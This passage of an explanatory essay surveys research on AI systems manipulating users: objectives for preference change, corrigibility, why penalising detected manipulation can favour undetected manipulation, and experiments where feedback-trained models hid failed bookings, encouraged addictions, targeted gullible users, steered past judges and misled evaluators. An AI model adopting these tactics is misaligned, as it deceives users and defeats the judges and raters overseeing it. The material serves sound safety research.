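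Adding up the rewards differently gives different results. Natural Bob would score three showings at −300, while converted Bob would score them at +300. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Someone must then decide which reward function to use for scoring each step before any policy can be called best.

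They compare eight ways of deciding, using Bob and several other invented people. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could push him into becoming one, but he would hate living as a poet.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek | Main tendency |
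|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Influence | Leave alone | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Rewards influence most freely |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Keep him as he started | Influence | Locks in starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Gives up on improving his preferences, and can still reward influence |
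| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, provided the system doesn't alter their course | Leave alone | Leave alone | Mostly recommends inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave natural Bob alone, keep feeding converted Bob | Influence | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One set the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Needs the designer's judgement |
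| ParetoUD | All of them, with a veto for each | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often recommends inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward because it doesn't count Bob's early dislike. If there is only one step, showing him a theory converts him, and the converted Bob scores that step at +100, compared with +10 for leaving him alone.

Scoring everything by a person's starting preferences can still give a system reason to influence them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he drifts away. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot goes on encouraging them after he might have come to question them. Retraining on Charlie's newer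 opinions may not help, because by then the chatbot has shaped those too. The system can also have reason to change the starting preferences. Scored by Derek's starting ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, which changes his preferences and leaves him miserable at every step.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the objectives that still permit influence. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and it requires that

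$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the total reward expected by the standards of cognitive state $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the objective picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making another worse off. This would allow a tutor to teach something that the pupil wants to learn now and will be glad to know afterwards. For Bob, it leaves only inaction, since natural Bob vetoes every showing.

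A version of Ana who still wanted to stay could block any reply that made her more likely to go, including one that gave her accurate facts about the job. ParetoUD prevents harm by these standards, but often by also preventing the AI from helping.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there is a right objective still to be found. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and +10 to being left alone. Once a nudge has energised her, she gives +100 to further nudges and −100 to being left alone, and she applies these scores even to times when she will be tired again.

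The states, actions, rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, and only the labels differ. Yet many people would say we should listen to natural Bob, and at least some would say we should listen to energised Diana. Any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so if these intuitions are right, it will get one case wrong.

One possible objection is that the model omits the relevant difference, which an objective could otherwise use: Bob came to believe falsehoods, while Diana exercised. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could write down every relevant fact in practice. Even a complete description would not settle the matter without a normative assumption, such as that false beliefs deprive a preference of its authority and exercise doesn't.

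Changing the numbers would not settle whether influence is worthwhile, because nothing in the model fixes a common scale for natural Bob and converted Bob. A defender of real-time reward could argue that if natural Bob really dreads conversion, his −100 should grow with the length of the run until influencing him is no longer worthwhile. But converted Bob could increase his own numbers in response, and natural Bob could then increase his penalty again, indefinitely.

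Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action changes it. No developer knows nearly that much about Ana. Even a developer who could observe every version of her would still have to decide which one the assistant should obey, so the missing counterfactual is only part of the difficulty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

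### Cutting the route through the person

The remaining proposals are narrower. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow a system to influence people but remove the reward for doing so. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy for a purposeful system to push somewhere bad. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer marks the delicate part $Z$ and picks a default action $\bar a$. Training then scores an action $a$ by

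$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

the utility that $a$ would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default action. In a causal diagram, this keeps the paths from action to reward that avoid $Z$ and cuts those that run through it.

Suppose Ana's assistant earns reward for arranging what she wants. Her wish to move is the delicate part, and the flat reply is the default. She would have wanted to stay after the flat reply, so the objective scores the accepted offer against a wish to stay, and the assistant gains nothing from having changed her mind. It also gains nothing from changing her mind by telling her the rent figure, unless the designer can distinguish informed changes of mind from other changes.

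An AI with no incentive to influence the human's answer may still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. Stability is a doubtful assumption for a language model that may have picked up manipulative phrases from its training text, since it could keep using them without any incentive to manipulate.

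The value of $Z$ under the default action has to come from outside, and experiments can supply it only for effects one step ahead. Suppose the assistant books a van. The booking saves Ana money, which should count towards the reward. It also makes the move feel settled, which changes her wish to go. To score the booking, the designer needs a world in which the booking affects her money but not her feelings. No experiment can put her in that world, so the designer has to calculate the result from a causal model.

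### Estimating how preferences would have moved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to learn such a model from data. A recommender shows a user a list of items, and the platform records which one the user picks. The record doesn't include the user's preferences, so the researchers assume a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item.

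A network learns from past histories to output a belief about the user's next preferences. The choice model uses that belief to predict the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network to improve the prediction. A new recommender can then be tested before release on simulated users. The recommender shows a list, the network updates the user's preferences, the choice model picks an item, and the cycle repeats.

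The researchers then need a standard for judging the shifts. They choose "safe" shifts that they trust not to be very harmful and measure how far a recommender $\pi$ departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user picked, $u_t^\pi$ the preferences the user has under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. If a user's picks are worth 10 in total by their current preferences but only 4 by the safe ones, $D$ is 6. A large distance suggests that the recommender created much of the user's preference for the items they picked.

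In one simulation, the learned model predicted preference shifts almost as well as the true dynamics would have allowed. By the researchers' metric, a recommender trained for long-run engagement did 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. But the simulated users' behaviour came from an existing model of preference change, so the result shows that the method can recover a pattern of that kind, not that real users follow one.

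The choice model and the safe baseline both come from outside the data. For the baseline, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues mainly propose the shifts users would undergo if a recommender picked items at random, to approximate having no recommender. This is workable for a video feed, but it is hard to see what it would mean for Ana, because an assistant that replied at random would not resemble a friend, a leaflet or silence. They also acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will fall on some harmless recommenders.

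### Accepting correction without steering it

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) protects a different human answer, the developers' decision to change a system's goal or shut it down. A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent either, because it is less likely to achieve its goal if it stops pursuing it. It might disable the off-switch or hide information that would lead someone to use it.

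The transformation first gives the system a free way to reject updates. Blocking them by costly means, such as sabotage, then becomes pointless. Next, it scores every action by its long-run value under the original goal if the system were to reject updates, whether or not the system does reject them. Finally, it adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

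Here $a_0$ is the action combined with rejecting updates, $a_1$ is the same action combined with accepting them, and $Q$ is the long-run value. The system maximises only the immediate reward, but that reward includes a forecast of long-run value.

Hudson illustrates this with an off-switch. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the switch carries a penalty of 1, the bonus is 0.5, and the human will want to stop the task once it begins.

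| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task, ignore stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, obey stop requests | 9 | 9.5 |
| Start the task, obey stop requests | 0 | 10.5 |

The action that was previously the worst is now the best. The system also has no reason to talk anyone out of asking it to stop, because its reward is the same whether or not they ask.

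Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and, under certain conditions, loses no performance until an update arrives, provided the original goal places no value on avoiding updates for its own sake. In one gridworld test, an agent had to disable an illegitimate shutdown signal but leave a legitimate one working. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did, including one that Hudson had hard-coded to accept legitimate updates. In another test, an update changed which fruit the agent should pick. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for being updated also worked well. Hudson hasn't tested the method on language models.

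One clear advantage of the method over the other counterfactual schemes is that an error in the forecast $Q$ doesn't weaken the incentive to accept an update, because the same forecast enters the score for accepting and for rejecting. Such an error can still make the system worse at its task. Developers must define the proper channels through which updates arrive, and Hudson lets them do so as widely or narrowly as they like. They must also ensure that the system loses something by disrupting those channels, since it would otherwise be indifferent to disrupting them.

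The original goal also comes from outside the transformation, and for Ana this matters most. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't make a system keep people informed, so the original goal has to do that. If the original goal is to earn approval, and the steering reply earns the most, the transformed assistant will still send it to Ana. Its developers will be able to retrain it if they notice that it is steering her.

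## How penalising detected manipulation can favour undetected manipulation

If the developers of Ana's assistant notice that it sometimes steers people, the obvious remedy is to run a detector over its replies during training and subtract reward whenever the detector flags one. The detector could be another model acting as judge, or a person with a checklist. Manipulation that the detector recognises would then no longer increase reward. But because the penalty depends on detection, it would also give an advantage to manipulation that the detector misses.

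### The break-even point

Let an honest reply earn a reward of 1. A manipulative reply earns $g$ if the detector misses it and $-c$ if the detector flags it, which happens with probability $d$. Here $g$ is greater than 1, because raters like the steered reply better as long as nothing warns them about it. On average, manipulation earns

$$(1-d)\,g - d\,c = g - d\,(g+c),$$

which is more than honesty earns when

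$$d < \frac{g-1}{g+c}.$$

With $g = 2$ and $c = 1$, the break-even is one third. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) use the same payoffs for lying and acknowledge that undetected lying remains the best policy under them.

The assistant now has two ways to manipulate Ana. It can tell her the crude lie that the offer expires tonight, which the detector catches 90% of the time. Or it can more subtly call staying "the comfortable option", which the detector catches 10% of the time. The expected reward is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.7$ for the crude lie and $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 1 = 1.7$ for the subtle wording.

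If three quarters of the assistant's manipulative replies are crude at the start, the detector catches 70% of them overall, which is more than twice the break-even rate. The average reward for a manipulative reply is then −0.1, even though subtle steering still earns 0.7 more than honesty. A developer who looked only at the average could easily conclude that training discourages manipulation. But training can raise or lower the probability of each kind of reply according to the reward for that kind, so what matters is the detection rate for the most rewarded kind of manipulation, not the average rate.

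Tests on a fixed collection of lies measure this kind of average. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, acknowledges that it covers models that researchers prompted or trained to lie, but not models trained directly against the detectors.

How far the mixture of replies shifts depends on $\beta$, the price of drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises reward minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

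$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting model is honest in 90% of its replies, crudely manipulative in 7.5% and subtly manipulative in 2.5%, and the preference model scores each kind of reply at its average reward. Ignoring false alarms, this gives the following shares.

| | Honest | Crude | Subtle | Flagged | Manipulative but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
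| Before training | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 93.4% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 52.1% | under 0.1% | 47.9% | 4.8% | 43.1% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 3.2% | under 0.1% | 96.8% | 9.7% | 87.1% |

The row for $\beta = 1$ is perhaps the most misleading. Alarms fall by about three quarters and total manipulation also falls, which gives the developer good reason to be pleased, but undetected manipulation rises by more than half.

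A larger penalty can deter the subtle move, but it also falls on honest replies that the detector wrongly flags. For the subtle move to earn less on average than an unflagged honest reply, $c$ has to exceed 8 at a detection rate of 10% and 98 at a rate of 1%. If the detector wrongly flags an honest reply with probability $f$, honesty earns $1 - f(1+c)$ on average. With $f = 2\%$ and $c = 98$ this is −0.98, compared with 1 for manipulation that the detector catches 1% of the time.

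If the detector flags subtle manipulation only as often as it flags honest replies, no penalty can work, because both kinds of reply incur it equally often and manipulation earns more reward when it isn't flagged. This is true of a detector whose only input is people's reports in Carey and Everitt's two games.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The argument also holds without a purpose-built detector, because a rater who might or might not suspect manipulation plays the same role. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the effects of training on human comparisons when the system observes everything and the raters observe only part of it.

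In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the user and CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can run the installation normally or suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further $r$, because the user minds it more than an open one.

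A rater reads only the log. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure or stopped after the drivers. The rater assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure and judges the log by its average value across these two possibilities. For $r = 1$, the table compares each option's true value with its apparent value, which is the value implied by the rater's choices.

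| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **CUDA installs half the time, $p_H = 0.5$** | | |
| Try, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| **CUDA installs one time in ten, $p_H = 0.9$** | | |
| Try, with errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |

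Training maximises the apparent value. In the upper half, it therefore picks the assistant that hides its errors. Hiding looks better than logging whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r},$$

which is the break-even formula with other numbers in it: an open failure earns −5, an unsuspected one 0 and a suspected one $-5-r$. With $r = 1$, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before hiding stops paying, so even odds are nowhere near enough.

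The rater in the lower half is that suspicious, and training no longer selects the assistant that hides errors. But CUDA now nearly always fails to install, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. Stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure, and the rater therefore suspects it too. Training instead selects an assistant that tries to install CUDA anyway with any errors visible, which leaves the user 3.5 worse off.

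Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing what a run is worth with what the rater thinks it is worth. Write $G(s)$ for the true total reward of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ for the total that the rater expects after seeing the observable part. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. For a policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ are the average true and apparent values, and a bar over an error marks its average. Then, relative to some reference policy:

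- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and people overrate it more.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. People underrate it less, but it serves them worse.

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 where honest logging has none. The hopeless attempt is overjustification.

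Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Take a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and one that looks best but isn't. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason fits in one line, since

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy that training picks has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and a lower true value. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, which can happen only if people overrate this policy more, or underrate it less, than the truly best one.

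Lang and colleagues also trained reward functions on a simulated rater's choices. The learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the threshold given by the formula, which confirms the algebra. The example has only seven states, so it provides little evidence of how often language models do the same.

Giving the learning algorithm information about the rater's beliefs helps in some cases, but in the upper half of the table the assistant still hides errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so comparisons can't show how much the user values each kind of success. A reward function that places a high value on success with suppressed messages therefore fits the data equally well. In the lower half, the algorithm with this information did find the right policy, but Lang and colleagues attribute this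 to luck.

Someone rating Ana's transcript is in a similar position to the rater with the log, because they can read every word but can't see how the phrase affected her. If anything, her case is harder, since an assistant that talks to Ana can change what she wants as well as what she believes. The theorem concerns people whose wants stay fixed, and it leaves out systems that tell people what happened.

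### When the argument fails

The break-even formula is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce undetected manipulation. Cundy and Gleave got honest models from some training runs and evasive ones from others.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model writes during training. If subtle steering made up one reply in a million and training sampled 100,000 replies, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them contained it. Whether models sample such replies is an empirical question, and the evidence so far isn't reassuring. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from a safety-trained model and used only random sampling to find replies that simulated users would reward. The model learned harmful replies within a few rounds, and when a judge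 filtered out its lies about failed bookings, the model learned to talk users out of booking. In Ana's case, the model probably writes steering replies from the start, because "the comfortable option" is an ordinary phrase that any assistant might use.

A tight limit on drift can also protect honesty, as the row for $\beta = 1$ shows. The developer chooses $\beta$, but a tight limit helps only if the starting model is honest, which has to be measured. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tried to separate the effect of the starting model's own deceptiveness from that of the preference model's tendency to score undetected lies highly. In most of their experiments, the two mattered about equally. A tight limit also holds back the improvements that the developer is training for. Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier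 developers will keep it tight, because recent methods for training reasoning models use ever smaller values of $\beta$.

Making manipulation harder to detect may also lose more reward than it saves in penalties. The worked example gave crude and subtle manipulation the same $g$, which probably overstates the reward for subtle manipulation, because a gentle nudge is likely to win less approval than a bold lie that the rater believes. At a detection rate of 10% and a penalty of 1, subtle manipulation earns more than honesty on average only if its reward when undetected exceeds about 1.22. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would have to prefer it to the honest reply about 56% of the time. If they preferred it 52% of the time, honesty would earn more on average.

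This can be calculated from $g$ and $d$, but both have to be measured. To measure them for subtle manipulation, a developer needs correctly labelled examples of subtly manipulative replies, but the detector is needed because such labels are hard to get.

The most hopeful possibility is that penalising crude manipulation makes the model more honest in general. The training that suppresses false deadlines changes weights that also help to produce subtler manipulation such as "the comfortable option", so both might become rarer. If the preference model can't distinguish crude from subtle manipulation, it may also score both at the average of −0.1, below honest answers. In that case the average detection rate would be the right measure.

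But the model could equally learn to avoid only the manipulation that gets flagged. The payoffs don't determine which happens, so only experiments can show which does. A more capable preference model should need fewer examples to tell the missed cases from the caught ones, which would make it less likely that the model learns to avoid both. Cundy and Gleave raise this worry about larger models, though Hollinsworth and colleagues later found less undetected deception in larger models when the detector was accurate.

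### Selection without intent

Penalising detected manipulation can favour undetected manipulation even if the assistant does not know that a detector exists. This happens when replies vary, the reward depends on whether the detector raises an alarm, and training makes well-rewarded replies more common. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this to camouflage. Predators eat the prey they can see, so later generations become harder to see, although no animal has decided to hide. The analogy does not explain how particular models come to behave as they do.

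*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies to machines a finer scale from zoology, due to Mitchell and Thompson. In passive deception, such as camouflage and mimicry, an organism gives off a misleading signal without doing anything in particular. In conditioned deception, a trigger sets off a learned response. Tactical deception, as in some primates and crows, is sophisticated behaviour that seems aimed at what others will believe. An assistant that writes "the comfortable option" because the phrase survived training could be deceiving passively. One that chose the phrase because it had worked out that it would get past a judge would be deceiving tactically.

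A probe trained to recognise an intention to deceive may miss cases where the assistant steers Ana out of habit, because there may be no such intention. A habit is easier to correct in one respect, since it won't change in response to a new detector until somebody trains the model against that detector, whereas a model that conceals things deliberately could adjust at once.

It is hard to tell from a model's stated reasoning which of these has happened. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on user feedback write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. This may be evidence of intent, but other researchers have found that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

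A model that behaves well only under observation may have no plan to deceive anyone. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* points out that replies that depend on whether someone is evaluating the model can score better than replies that don't. Training can therefore favour models that recognise evaluations and behave differently in them.

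## Experiments that train on user approval and filter it with a judge

Experiments can test whether training shifts a model from manipulation that a judge catches to manipulation it misses. Williams and colleagues ran an early one in November 2024, using small language models and simulated users. They trained the models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because companies get these ratings for free and have commercial reasons to please the users who give them.

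### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers had a language model write about 128,000 opening situations, which fell into four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants to give in to it | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
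| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the failure | To hide the failure |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, because the simulated experience is always pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

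A language model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the first group more probable and replies like those in the second group less probable. Unlike the Bradley–Terry method, it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model talked to the next batch of users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

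The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. At the start it behaved acceptably almost everywhere, though it did worse in some of the advice conversations and tended to agree with people about politics. By the end, its behavior had changed drastically. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and compared it to a temporary loan.

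In the booking setting, the model used three tactics: claiming that the booking had gone through, questioning whether the user should travel at all, and acting as if it had never called the tool, for instance by asking for more details.

Training had similar effects on three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also carried over to settings outside the model's training. For example, a model trained only on advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

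### Two users in a hundred

Some people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction presumably won't reward it for encouraging the addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who would reward harmful replies, and others, who wouldn't. The model could read notes on each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

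Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while it gave everyone else normal advice.

A short calculation explains why rarity gave so little protection. Let $q$ be the probability, judging from the notes and the conversation, that a user is gameable. Compared with normal advice, suppose a harmful reply gains $a$ in rating from a gameable user and loses $b$ with anyone else. It raises the expected rating when

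$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b.$$

If the model had no information to tell users apart, $q$ would be 0.02 for everyone, and harmful replies would raise the average rating only if $a$ were more than 49 times $b$. With informative notes, $q$ is close to 1 for two users in a hundred and close to 0 for the rest. Harmful replies to only those two then raise the average rating. This holds however few such users there are, although a smaller group provides fewer training examples.

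The model could learn to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Follow-up experiments used equal numbers of gameable users and others. In some, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

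To see whether a developer would notice the behaviour, the researchers ran two tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contain no notes about a dependent user, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour. But even models trained on gameable users alone often scored no worse, so the targeting of gameable users can't be the whole explanation, and a model's resistance to wrong quiz answers is evidently a poor test of whether it will encourage someone to gamble.

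Reading real conversations would work better, but an average could still hide harm to a small group of users. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, its overall rate of harm would be 2%. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable user.

### Safety data and judges

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which made it look safer even though it wasn't much safer. This is probably because the safety examples had no notes about gameable users, so the model could behave well on all of them and still treat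 those users badly.

The second remedy was a judge. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed the ones it considered harmful, which kept them from counting as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to judge by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the thumbs-down examples instead of thrown away

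The judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably help. The judges also failed in two quite different ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through, and this behaviour was worse than what those mild examples contained.

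In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from lying about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge still let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the failed tool call hidden from the user and its instructions gave concealed errors as an example of deception.

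### From lying to steering

The booking result is the clearest direct case of the selection argument because it shows each part of the argument. An honest mention of the error gets a bad rating. Lying and steering both avoid the bad rating, but the judge catches lying far more often. The model already used steering before anyone added a judge. Once the vetoes had removed the lies from the good examples, steering could take their place.

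In the first three versions, the model learned nothing from a vetoed conversation, so the veto was a very weak penalty. The fourth version applied a stronger penalty by training against the vetoed replies, but Williams and colleagues report the same shift toward steering.

It is also a direct case of manipulation followed by deference. A user who has been talked out of a trip says to forget it, and the assistant complies. A developer who checked only whether the assistant followed its users' final instructions would find nothing wrong. The lie leaves a record that someone can compare with the facts, since the user will turn up at the airport without a ticket. But a user who was persuaded to stay home because of the weather may never find out that they were manipulated, just as Ana may never learn how the phrase "the comfortable option" affected her decision.

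The judge was probably capable of recognising the steering it missed. To measure how often the trained model steered people, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini again, this time with a measure for nudging the user not to book. The same model therefore seems to recognise the tactic when asked about it specifically but miss it when asked about harm in general. This means a judge's true positive rate depends partly on whether the developer has already thought of the tactic. A developer who had read this study could add steering to the judge's instructions. That would probably help with bookings, but the model could still learn another tactic that the instructions don't cover.

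### How much the simulation can show

The set-up made manipulation easier to learn than it would be in practice. The booking tool always failed, so honest replies always earned less approval. A real tool would fail only occasionally, and most honest replies would report a successful booking. In the advice setting, trying cigarettes or gambling always led to a pleasant experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The unrealistic frequencies matter less given the 2% result, which suggests that a model can learn a harmful tactic that works only in rare situations, provided it can recognise them.

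The simulated users were language models whose prompts determined whether they were gameable, so real people may rate differently. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would give ratings like those of the gameable simulated users, because they like being agreed with, think about the short term or can't see what the assistant has done. Some users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback is enough to spread false information through a model trained on it. These are good reasons to expect gameable feedback, but they don't establish what share of users provide it or which tactics work on them.

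The experiments also covered only short conversations. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. The models are very small by the standards of 2026, and the effect of scale is unclear. A stronger model should be better at recognising which users are gameable, but a developer could also use a stronger judge. Williams and colleagues ruled out testing on real users as costly and ethically doubtful, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might harm them.

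### Human evaluators with a time limit

Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply. It can't single out gullible annotators, so it has to rely on tactics that work on annotators in general.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such tactics with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which was correct if it passed a full set of tests.

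The researchers trained on proxies for the evaluators' verdicts, not on the verdicts themselves. For reading, they tried two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. For programming, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people check programs in a similar way, using 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

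The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

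| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models barely got better at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

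The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in their errors. A few gullible people don't account for the averages either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained.

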